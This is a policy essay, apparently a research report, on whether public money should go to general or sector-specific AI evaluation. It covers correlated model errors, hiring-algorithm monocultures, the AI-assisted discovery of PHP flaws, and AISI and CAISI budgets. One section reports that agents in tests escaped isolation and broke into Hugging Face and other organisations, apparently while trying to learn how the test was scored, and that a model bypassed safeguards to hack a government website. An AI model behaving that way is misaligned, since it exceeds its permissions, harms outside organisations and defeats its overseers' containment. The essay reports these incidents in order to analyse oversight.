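Buying from different suppliers gives less protection than the example suggests, because their products tend to fail on the same cases. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined commercial AI services from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon on eleven datasets, with three services for each task. On one dataset of spoken commands, the services got 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the recordings wrong. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings (0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472), but they failed together on 12.9%.

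All three services failed together more often than they would by chance on each of the eleven datasets. Some cases may be harder than others, but Toups and colleagues deliberately did not adjust for this because a case that is hard for a model can be easy for a person. For example, they easily labelled the faces that every emotion recognition service got wrong.

The study also followed the services for three years. When one service improved, only about 10% of the improvement was on cases that both its rivals got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed. Most of the benefit went to people who already had a product that worked for them. A public body that rewards higher average scores could therefore do little for people whom every product fails.

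Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether shared components cause shared failures. They measured the overlap as

H = share of people whom every model fails ÷ share expected if failures were independent

If two lenders' models each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, both will wrongly refuse the same person 1% of the time. H is the actual rate divided by this expected rate, so if both wrongly refuse 5% of applicants, H is 5. The researchers trained models on credit and census data, using either the same records for each model or separate records from the same source. Sharing records generally raised H, though not in every comparison.

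The results for shared general-purpose models were mixed. The failures of image classifiers built on a common model, CLIP, overlapped less than those of classifiers trained from scratch. In the text experiments, failures overlapped most when the researchers left the common model unchanged and trained only a small final layer. So two products built on one model do not necessarily share all its faults, particularly if their suppliers alter it. But the models tested were small by today's standards, and many suppliers now add instructions to a language model without changing it, which seems closer to the case with the most overlap.

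More recently, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 350 language models from many developers. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. The problem may therefore grow as models improve.

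The 60% figure leaves out how often both models are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that includes this. Suppose two models each get 20 out of 100 questions wrong. They both miss 10 of the same questions, and give the same wrong answer on 6 of those. They agree on 60% of their joint errors, but on only 20% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong (6 out of 30). The 20% figure is more useful to a hospital that wants to know how often a second model would fail to expose a mistake by the first.

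Asking more models does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but the majority did not always choose it.

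Shared errors can affect the tests as well. Kim and colleagues used models to mark other models' answers and found that each marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. If every sector used the same automated marker, they could all approve the same mistakes. This is another reason to check such markers against specialists' marking.

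### Rejection by one vendor's algorithms

The best evidence from real decisions comes from pymetrics, which made hiring software. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and an algorithm for each job then recommended them or did not. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

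Of the people who applied for ten jobs, 4% were recommended for none. The algorithms rejected an average of 41.8% of applications. If each application had that chance of rejection, independent of the others, only about 1 applicant in 6,000 would be rejected for all ten jobs (0.418 to the power of 10). This comparison is rough, since people who apply for ten jobs may be weaker candidates, but the researchers' more careful baseline also predicts fewer complete rejections than occurred.

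They then ran 939 applicants through 495 of the algorithms. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But an applicant choosing among plausible jobs would have to apply for 25 to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US employers, rejection for every job was about as common as it would be if decisions were independent. Those employers probably used a mixture of human judgement and different vendors' software. The jobs also differed from those in the pymetrics data, so the shared vendor may not explain all of the difference.

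Some of the overlap probably came from shared data. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could count against the applicant in every application screened by Pymetrics during that time.

A central test of the vendor could have missed part of the harm. US regulators may suspect discrimination when a racial group's recommendation rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Across all jobs combined, every group met that standard. When the researchers looked at each job separately, 10.6% of the jobs they could assess fell short of it for Black applicants. Someone has to check individual employers' jobs to find these shortfalls, even though one company built all the algorithms.

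*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that monoculture does less harm than its critics suppose. If three people compete for two jobs, one goes without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. A candidate the first employer rejects can still be the second employer's top choice, because the first employer's choice is no longer available. Simulations by Kim and colleagues offer some support. When all the simulated employers used one language model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from.

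The objection is a good one for hiring, but it depends on a fixed number of jobs, and correct diagnoses are not limited in that way. If ten hospitals use a model that misses an unusual form of sepsis, a missed case in one hospital does not make the right treatment more likely for a patient in another. Hedden and Raghavan also accept that a single algorithm can lose useful information that several would provide. Their strongest point for general testing is that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct when one algorithm makes all the decisions.

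### AI models and the flaws in PHP

A criminal can use the same model against a hospital, a bank or a government department. In October 2026, flaws in the programming language PHP gave some idea of how far the effects could reach. The Google-owned security firm Wiz estimates that PHP runs about 70% of the world's websites.

PHP is not an AI system, and the people who found the flaws were trying to protect it. According to The Korea Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026), the security firm Calif found them in August using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Wiz found them independently a few weeks later with help from the same model and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. PHP's developers learned of the flaws privately and planned to release a fix on 21 October, but details leaked the day before.

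Governments and companies around the world shut down their own websites because flaws in PHP could let an attacker take over a server without a password. The Straits Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI uncovers flaws in code* (2026) reports emergency maintenance at insurers, transport operators and media companies. NDTV Profit's *Government Websites Go Offline In Europe After Critical PHP Flaws Uncovered* (2026) reports that several Dutch hospital websites also went offline, and Information Age's *Govt sites go down after AI finds 'critical' PHP vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the Australian Bureau of Statistics website was unavailable for a time. Many of these shutdowns were precautions, so the number of sites that went offline is a poor measure of how many attackers broke in.

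Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems* (2026) describes a campaign of real attacks that reached servers in four countries. Investigators found AI tools among the attackers' software, but it is unclear what the attackers used them for. ETN's Finnish report *PHP-hyökkäykset leviävät* (2026) cites figures from the security company Check Point, which recorded attempted attacks on about one organisation in ten worldwide. The share was 20% in telecommunications, 18% in education and 16% in media. These figures cover only attempts that Check Point observed, and most of them may have failed.

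Repairing the servers was harder than finding the flaws. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that nearly a week after the fix came out, 11.2 million PHP services were running a repaired version and 32.5 million a vulnerable one. Most servers were on a version that had received its last update four years earlier. The count is uncertain because more than 60 million other services do not show their version and some repaired ones still show an old version number. To make the repair, each organisation had to know where it used PHP and have somebody who could update it, and many evidently did not.

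Wiz says the flaws had existed for decades, and that building a working attack on them was close to the limit of what human researchers could do until AI models made it much easier. A test before release might have warned governments that models were reaching this level. The decision about release would still have been difficult, because withholding GPT-5.6 Sol would also have kept it from the people who used it to find the flaws.

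US senators worry about a similar attack on banks. MeriTalk (2026), which covers government technology, reports that a statement accompanying a spending bill released on 16 November warned that AI models could create risks for the whole financial system by exploiting flaws that banks do not yet know about. The statement is not evidence that such an attack has happened. The Treasury would have to brief lawmakers on those risks within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The bill would leave the Treasury's main cybersecurity account unchanged at $59 million.

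Biological misuse would also cross sector lines. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) lists the theft of an advanced model to speed up work on biological weapons as a possible catastrophe. A hospital can treat patients and report unusual illnesses, but it cannot see what people ask a model. Testing before release seems more valuable here than for software flaws, because a software update cannot undo harm to the human body. Detection still matters, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* says the UK plans a national laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. This reasoning is based on how such an attack would work, and there is no equivalent here of the PHP case to check it against.

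### Agents that enter other organisations' systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers in every field. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. The evaluation organisation METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks.

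There were other such cases. Anthropic said at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during tests that were set up wrongly. According to The Straits Times, it emerged in September that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. The brief account does not make clear whether the model reached any personal records, which would make the incident much more serious.

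None of these models was in use at a hospital or bank at the time, so health and financial regulators had no product to inspect. Kierans and colleagues had warned of this gap a year earlier. They wrote that rules for high-risk uses apply to particular applications, such as software that assesses job candidates, but the underlying model may become dangerous during training, before there is an application to regulate. They added that companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods, where regulators cannot see them.

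The July attacks complicate the case for general testing because they happened during tests. More tests of dangerous abilities could give agents more opportunities to escape, unless the tests are run in secure environments. Public money could help small evaluators set these up. But OpenAI and Anthropic have plenty of money and engineers, so a free public tool would probably not have changed what they did.

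Legal liability might have had more effect. Kierans and colleagues point out that the operator of a nuclear plant remains liable for harm others cause if its security was inadequate, and they want AI companies to be similarly liable for harm from their systems. A company that expected to pay for every break-in would have a stronger reason to contain its agents. This would cost the public little, although courts would have to decide what counts as adequate security for a technology that changes every few months.

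### Advice from general assistants

Someone might ask the same AI assistant whether to stop taking a medicine, how to combine several debts, and how to fight an eviction. If three companies sold separate products for these purposes, it would be fairly clear which regulator should check each one. But the developer of a general assistant can say that it offers none of these services in particular. The UK's medicines regulator has a similar difficulty with wellness products.

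Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain why rules written for older AI fit these assistants badly. A model that scores loan applications has a defined task, so an evaluator can compare its predictions with actual repayments, limit the test to loan applications, and expect another evaluator to get the same result. A general assistant has no defined task. Rules for the model as a whole have to leave out the details that make its uses risky, such as the confidentiality of a client's legal papers or the age of a child reading a story. Regulators then tend to rely on the model's size or the computing power used to train it, which are easy to measure but poor guides to harm.

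The quality of the advice is a reasonable concern. In the Oxford trial, members of the public who consulted general models chose the right level of medical care no more often than people without them. The Colombian benchmark allows a rough estimate for law. If the best model's 90.5% accuracy applied to people's own problems and its errors were independent, someone who asked ten questions would have a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. The actual chance may be higher, because people leave out facts that a test question includes, or lower, because many of their questions are simpler.

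The European Union's AI Act partly addresses general-purpose models. According to Kierans and colleagues, the Act classes a system as high-risk mainly for its intended uses and predictable misuses, in fields such as employment and essential services. It places separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, whatever their intended use. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

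Officials can also consider a model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it. Reach is a sensible measure when the concern is correlated failure. It is less relevant to bad advice, because a patient asking about medicine at home is not a business user, and a small model can also give dangerous answers.

Wang and colleagues would rather regulate uses and their effects, including everything else that contributes to the harm. This approach works well when a bank offers its customers an assistant, because a regulator can hold the bank responsible and test the assistant for its intended purpose. It is harder to apply when the user chooses the purpose. A health regulator could still treat medical advice as a use of a general assistant, but only if the law gave it authority over a product that its developer does not sell for medicine.

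### Defences where the harm occurs

Supporters of sector funding can accept that all these risks cross sector lines and still argue that the harm falls on particular organisations. A hospital loses access to its records, a bank cannot process payments, or a power company loses control of its equipment. Each needs its own defences, a backup and staff who have practised working without the usual system, and a better benchmark does not provide these.

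They can add that central testing did not prevent the incidents of 2026. AISI was already examining leading models before release when the websites went offline and the agents escaped. This is good evidence that model tests are not sufficient, but weaker evidence that they are worth little, because they were not meant to find flaws in PHP and any incidents they prevented would not have been reported.

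Central testing saves less once sectors have their own recovery plans, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose shared faults cost each of ten sectors 10 million in an average year. Central testing that catches 30% of the faults saves 3 million per sector, or 30 million in total. A recovery plan that shortens outages by three quarters saves 7.5 million in one sector, so plans in four sectors save as much as central testing. Once all ten sectors have plans, the faults cost each sector 2.5 million, and central testing saves only 0.75 million per sector. A recovery plan also helps when the cause is a flood or a power cut. But it cannot help a patient who has already followed bad advice, and it does little about a stolen database.

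The table gives a judgement on what each kind of spending could have done about the four problems.

| | General spending | Sector spending | Beyond either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many organisations rely on one model | Some help: an institute could publish which models make the same errors | Much help: a regulator could record who relies on which model and require backups | Creating alternatives whose errors are independent |
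| A model helps attackers in any sector | Some help: audits of widely used software find flaws early | Much help: staff who know what software they run can repair it quickly | Keeping details secret until a fix is ready |
| An agent enters outside systems | Little help: the developers could already afford secure test sites | Little help: stronger defences might have stopped some break-ins | Making developers contain their agents |
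| A general assistant gives specialist advice | Some help: trials could measure what people do with the advice | Some help: doctors, lawyers and financial advisers could write and mark the cases | Deciding which regulator is responsible |

The first general entry would take little work, since Kim and colleagues measured shared errors using results that benchmark organisations had already collected. Listing which hospitals and banks use which model would take more work, and sector regulators would have to combine their lists to see how far one fault could spread.

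In the PHP case, the sector spending that would have helped would have come from a different budget from AI evaluation. A hospital's IT staff update its servers, and they need no knowledge of AI evaluation to do it. A government could therefore have doubled its spending on AI benchmarks, or on clinicians who assess triage tools, without getting any vulnerable servers updated. The UK's response to the incidents includes AI tools for finding weaknesses across critical infrastructure, but someone in each organisation will still have to fix what the tools find.

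## Who already pays, and what would go unfunded

Much of the spending that protects people from faulty AI is hard to find in a list of AI programmes. A hospital, for example, pays for server updates out of its IT budget, and a regulator that assigns two engineers to AI seldom records this as AI spending. Governments announce a few sums for testing, but no accounting rule requires AI companies to report what they spend on tests. This makes additionality, or how much public money adds to what would be spent anyway, difficult to judge even where a government spends a lot.

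### What governments have announced

AISI puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not specify over how many years. The money would raise AISI's annual funding by 61%, to £106 million, if spread over three years, or by 36%, to £90 million, if spread over five.

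Two other UK entries overlap. The government has given £10.5 million to a Centre for AI Measurement. The National Physical Laboratory leads the centre, which will help firms develop and pilot assurance tools. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* reports that the centre is part of the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. If all the centre's money comes from the fund, only £0.5 million remains for other work.

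The US spending deal for fiscal 2026 (which ended in September 2026) gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement science. According to MeriTalk, this included up to $10 million for CAISI. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI had received the same amount in each of the two previous years.

The table lists the main sums as of 3 December 2026. Some are requests or estimates rather than money that anyone can spend.

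| Body or programme | Amount | Period | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | Each financial year | General |
| UK AI Security Institute, extra money | £120 million | From October 2026, length unstated | General |
| UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund, including the Centre for AI Measurement | £11 million | Length unstated | Mixed |
| UK R&D Procurement Scheme, extra money | £60 million or £80 million | From October 2026, length unstated | Mixed |
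| UK grants to regulators for AI skills and tools | £10 million | February 2024 announcement | Sector |
| MHRA's AI Airlock | £1.2 million a year | 2026 to 2029 | Sector |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | From October 2026, length unstated | Sector |
| UK National Cyber Shield | £60 million | From October 2026, length unstated | Mixed |
| UK vulnerability centre | £70 million | From October 2026, length unstated | Mixed |
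| NIST's AI research, including CAISI | At least $55 million | Fiscal 2026 | General |
| CAISI's share of that money | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | General |
| CAISI, White House request | $28 million | Fiscal 2027 | General |
| CAISI, under the bill H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | General |
| CAISI, the bill's sponsor's estimate of its needs | About $100 million a year | Open-ended | General |
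| US testbeds in farming, transport and other fields | No sum in the AI Action Plan | Since 2025 | Sector |
| EU testing facilities in four fields | €40 million to €60 million each | Five years from 2023 | Sector |

### Why the totals mislead

The security programmes are the hardest to classify because their main purpose is not to test whether AI products are safe. The AI Biosecurity Lab will use AI to detect biological threats, and the vulnerability centre will use it to find weak points in critical infrastructure. They are relevant because supporters of sector funding see defences like these as an alternative to testing models. Counting only assurance would remove £230 million from the table.

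The R&D Procurement Scheme pays firms to develop solutions for health and care, and for AI security, assurance and safe adoption. HM Treasury does not say how it will divide the money between these areas, and its figure of £60 million differs from the £80 million in techUK's *Budget Bytes*. The Centre for AI Measurement could also count as either general or sector-specific investment. A better way to measure uncertainty would serve every sector, but if the centre pilots its tools mostly in hospitals, much of what it learns will be about hospitals.

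Sector spending is harder to count than general spending because most of it is part of regulators' ordinary budgets. The FCA's budget was about £780 million in 2025–26, nearly twelve times AISI's. If the FCA spent 1% of that on examining firms' use of AI, it would be spending £7.8 million a year, more than six times the cost of the AI Airlock, and that spending would not appear in any list of AI programmes. The FDA's budget was about $7.2 billion in fiscal 2024, and 1% of that is seven times CAISI's appropriation.

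Suppose that a country's health, finance and transport regulators together spend £1.5 billion a year. If 0.5% of that goes on AI, they spend £7.5 million on it, about a ninth of AISI's £66 million budget. If 5% does, they spend £75 million, more than AISI's whole budget. Nobody outside the regulators can tell which is closer to the truth, so published sums are weak evidence of whether a country favours general tools. Some general spending is hidden too, because AISI lists its priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing separately from its budget.

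techUK counts at least £415 million for AI security in the October 2026 package, of which AISI gets 29%. HM Treasury's list of items includes no money for health, financial or transport regulators to assess AI products. techUK also points out that the government's roadmap for outside assurance firms "has no dedicated funding line". techUK has an interest in saying this because it is a delivery partner on the roadmap, but the Treasury's list supports the claim.

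The £10 million for regulators' AI skills and tools was the clearest attempt to fund sector capacity directly, but within months a House of Commons committee called it insufficient. Split equally among ten regulators, it would give each £1 million, enough to employ perhaps three or four specialists for three years.

### CAISI and the 2027 budget

CAISI's budget also depends on what one counts. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, start from $11 million for 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal IT projects, for a total of about $15 million. It says AISI has almost six times that amount. Compared with the appropriation alone, AISI would have almost nine times as much.

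CAISI may have to repay the whole loan, which would eventually cost it a year's appropriation. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* reports that the fund has prioritized full repayment since May 2025, although urgent cybersecurity projects can still ask for easier terms.

The White House asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $28 million for 2027, partly to test commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats and to study leading Chinese models. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. NIST says it would protect its AI work, but testing AI in other sciences also requires measurement experts in those fields. The request would also end the $175 million Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which advises small manufacturers, though the House committee's version would keep it. Ending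 the partnership would remove one way small firms might have learned to use the results of general AI testing, even as spending on that testing increased.

H.R. 9363 would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year. The bill passed committee unanimously (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate appropriations bill. The sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told a hearing that CAISI would need "closer to $100 million a year". He had offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it. According to FedScoop, he explained that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a ceiling that stopped the committee from authorising more than $20 million.

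The $100 million figure is a politician's estimate with no published costing. If each specialist cost $400,000 a year including computing (an invented figure), $10 million would pay for 25 people, $20 million for 50 and $100 million for 250. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the same hearing that testing experts could easily earn more in private firms, so the real cost per person may be higher. More money would not give CAISI authority either, because, as Transformer notes, neither the rest of the federal government nor the AI companies have to listen to it.

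Congress had not settled any of this funding by early December. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October, but none of the twelve annual spending bills was law on 30 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. The House Appropriations Committee approved the bill that covers NIST in May, and the Senate Appropriations Committee published a draft of its own version on 12 November. Its summary of that draft, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and no separate figure for CAISI.

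Temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December. Trapnell (2026) wrote in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that another extension at existing levels was the most likely outcome, and Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits on Iran* described talks on an extension into late March. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) report in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that on 3 December the Senate's Republican leader took a procedural step that would let senators attach an extension to other year-end bills. Unless Congress made an exception for CAISI, an extension to late March would keep its funding at a rate of about $10 million a year, giving it roughly $5 million for the first half of the fiscal year. H.R. 9363 would lapse if it did not become law before the new Congress met in January.

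### What companies already pay for

Developers pay for most of the testing of their own models, and some of that testing benefits everyone. OpenAI paid for HealthBench and for the audit that found the PHP flaws. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined philanthropic donors in a fund for outside research on AI safety. The fund had more than $10 million, about as much as CAISI gets in a year. But a company decides which tests to run and publish. It has good commercial reasons to find faults that would embarrass it or drive customers away, and weaker reasons to look for harms that nobody would trace to its model.

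The government counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the UK in 2024. They employed about 12,500 people and added about £1 billion to the economy, roughly fifteen times AISI's annual funding. The market may still need help despite its size, because only 84 of the firms specialised in AI assurance. The rest included consultancies and technology companies that also sold many other services, and advice on complying with data-protection law can count as assurance even if nobody tests a model. In its roadmap, the government identified problems with the quality of services, skills, access to information and innovation. With those problems, buyers may have no way to judge many of the reports they pay for.

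Regulated industries also pay their regulators. About 46% of the FDA's budget in fiscal 2024 came from industry fees. In fiscal 2026 a company paid about $579,000 for review of a high-risk device that needed full approval, while a small business paid a quarter of that. Most AI devices take a route for products similar to ones already on sale, where the standard fee was about $26,000. These fees pay for people to examine the evidence, and the company pays separately to produce it. The FCA gets its whole budget from the firms it regulates. If it needs more AI specialists, it can raise its fees, so a government grant to hire them might only save banks money.

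Insurers could pay for testing because they lose money when a product they cover does harm. An insurer might require the triage hospital to test its tool every quarter, or charge it less for doing so. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for AI that underperforms since 2018, and insurers in the Lloyd's market began to cover losses from faulty AI tools in 2025. But around the same time, some US insurers were asking regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

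Correlated failure may explain some of this caution. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 organisations, each with a 1% chance per year of a £1 million claim. It will pay out £10 million a year on average. If the failures are independent, its costs will fall between about £4 million and £16 million in 95 years out of 100, so it can set a premium without much risk. If all 1,000 use one model and fail together, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £1 billion in the other. Insurers are therefore more likely to pay for tests of individual products than to take on the risk of a shared fault, and they have no reason to test for harms that never lead to a claim.

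Audit laws can make companies spend more without money from the state budget. Illinois and California now provide for audits of AI. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, already requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing their models. How much testing such laws produce depends on what the auditor has to check. If the auditor checks only whether a company followed its safety plan, a company with a weak plan can pass. An audit of a developer also will not show whether nurses trust a triage tool too much.

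### Who chooses the examiner

An audit firm that depends on the company it examines has a reason to be lenient, since a harsh report could lose it the next contract. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid their own auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in their smoke, but the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that 59% did.

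The researchers then changed the audit system for a random selection of plants. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent teams repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement was due to the central fund.

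Chimney emissions are also easier to recheck than a language model's performance. A second team can measure emissions from the same chimney, but two honest evaluators of a triage tool may choose different test cases and disagree about which errors are dangerous. Without agreed methods, it is hard to tell a lenient audit from one that is reasonable but different. This is a good argument for public spending on measurement science, which makes the audits that companies pay for more trustworthy.

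A levy can pay for AI examiners much as the central fund did in Gujarat. Every developer contributes, perhaps in proportion to its sales, and a public body picks the examiner, so an examiner would not lose income by giving a developer a bad report. A levy of 0.1% on £20 billion of sales would raise £20 million a year, enough for more than 16 programmes the size of the AI Airlock. Developers could still lobby over the rate, and a regulator that depends on a few large contributors may hesitate to anger them.

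Since 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers have shared the cost of the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, so neither side controls all its income. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which buys cars and crash-tests them, and they want accurate results because they pay for the accidents. No group of companies has such a clear interest in accurate results for AI, though hospital insurers might come close.

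In-kind support raises the same problem. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is spending on the lab. The credits probably cost the companies much less than their listed value. The conflict of interest is mild while the lab is looking for dangerous germs, but it would be serious if the lab had to report that one of the companies' models helps people make such germs.

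### Creating customers instead of paying for tests

Some people would rather have government create demand for assurance and leave private firms to supply it. If the law required an outside test of every triage tool, or the NHS refused to buy tools without one, suppliers would have to pay for tests and assurance firms would hire more staff. Taxpayers would then pay mainly for enforcement. techUK likes the UK's procurement scheme partly because it creates demand for assurance, and NTIA expected audit requirements to have a similar effect.

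Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan have drafted a federal version. According to Transformer, CAISI would license independent organisations to audit models, and leading AI companies would have to hire one, but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. The draft also includes the $100 million for CAISI. Even a market for audits needs some public spending, because someone has to decide which auditors are competent and check their work.

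The argument for creating demand is strong when buyers are large and faults would cost them money. Big banks validated their models long before anyone offered them grants. The argument is weaker for small hospitals. In a hypothetical case, testing a triage tool costs £100,000 and would prevent £5,000 of harm at each of 40 small hospitals. The test is worth £200,000 in total, but no hospital would pay for it alone. If the law required each hospital to buy its own test, they would spend £4 million to prevent £200,000 of harm, and some would sensibly give up on the tool. The hospitals could share one test, but somebody has to organise them, and CHAI's attempt to do something similar failed.

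The supplier could pay for the test and spread the cost over its customers. This would work for faults in the product itself, if an independent body chose the examiner. It would not cover differences between the hospitals, which each hospital has to test for on its own patients.

Other tests have no natural buyer. A developer gains nothing by showing that its model makes the same mistakes as its rivals' models. Nobody sells a product that depends on repeating the Oxford trial with newer chatbots. The people who would benefit from a test in a language with few paying customers cannot easily pool their money to commission it. A government could require companies to pay for such tests, but deciding which tests to require would first take research that few companies would fund.

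### The strongest claims on public money

If a triage supplier planned to spend £700,000 on tests and the government gives it £1 million for a £1 million programme, the public has bought £300,000 of new testing and given the supplier a £700,000 subsidy.

By this standard, the general spending with the strongest claim is independent testing of models for dangerous abilities, before release and by people with access to classified knowledge. Companies run such tests themselves, but no customer pays for a second opinion. Transformer reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on three recent models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI, the UK's well-funded public institute, and none from CAISI, its poorly funded US counterpart. This is some direct evidence that independent testing adds something, since the companies' own tests had evidently missed those vulnerabilities. Two companies'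 documents are a small sample, and AISI may owe its success to better access or staff as much as to money. The comparison also suggests that extra funding for such testing would add more in the United States than in the UK, which has just promised AISI £120 million.

There is also a strong case for public funding of measurement science, secret test questions that need constant renewal, studies of errors shared between rival models, and repeated trials with the public. All of this work helps people who would not pay for it. The case for funding evaluation software is weaker than it was in 2024, because Inspect already exists and companies that use it have their own reasons to help maintain it.

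The best-supported case for public funding in any sector is for pooled data and monitoring in small hospitals. Independent US hospitals have been falling further behind larger systems in testing, so the market has not met their needs so far. The case for funding specialists at regulators is strong where fees do not cover them. US rules, for example, do not require approval of driving software in cars, so regulators collect no fee for it. Schools, police forces and council social work departments also have little money for testing and attract few assurance firms. Large banks and makers of self-driving vehicles have the weakest case because they can afford to test their own products and mostly do.

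These judgements are more reliable about who lacks money now than about what a grant would change. A small hospital might use a grant to replace money it had planned to spend on monitoring, and an AI company might fund more independent testing if AISI closed. Governments rarely find out what their grants changed because they choose which applicants to fund and then count only what those applicants do.

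Funders could learn more by choosing recipients at random when too many suitable organisations apply. Suppose 40 hospitals qualify for £100,000 grants to test their AI, and the government funds 20 at random. A year later, 16 of the funded hospitals have tested their tools, and so have 10 of the others. The programme appears to have cost £125,000 per hospital that ran tests. But about 10 of the 16 would probably have tested their tools anyway, so the cost was about £333,000 for each additional hospital.
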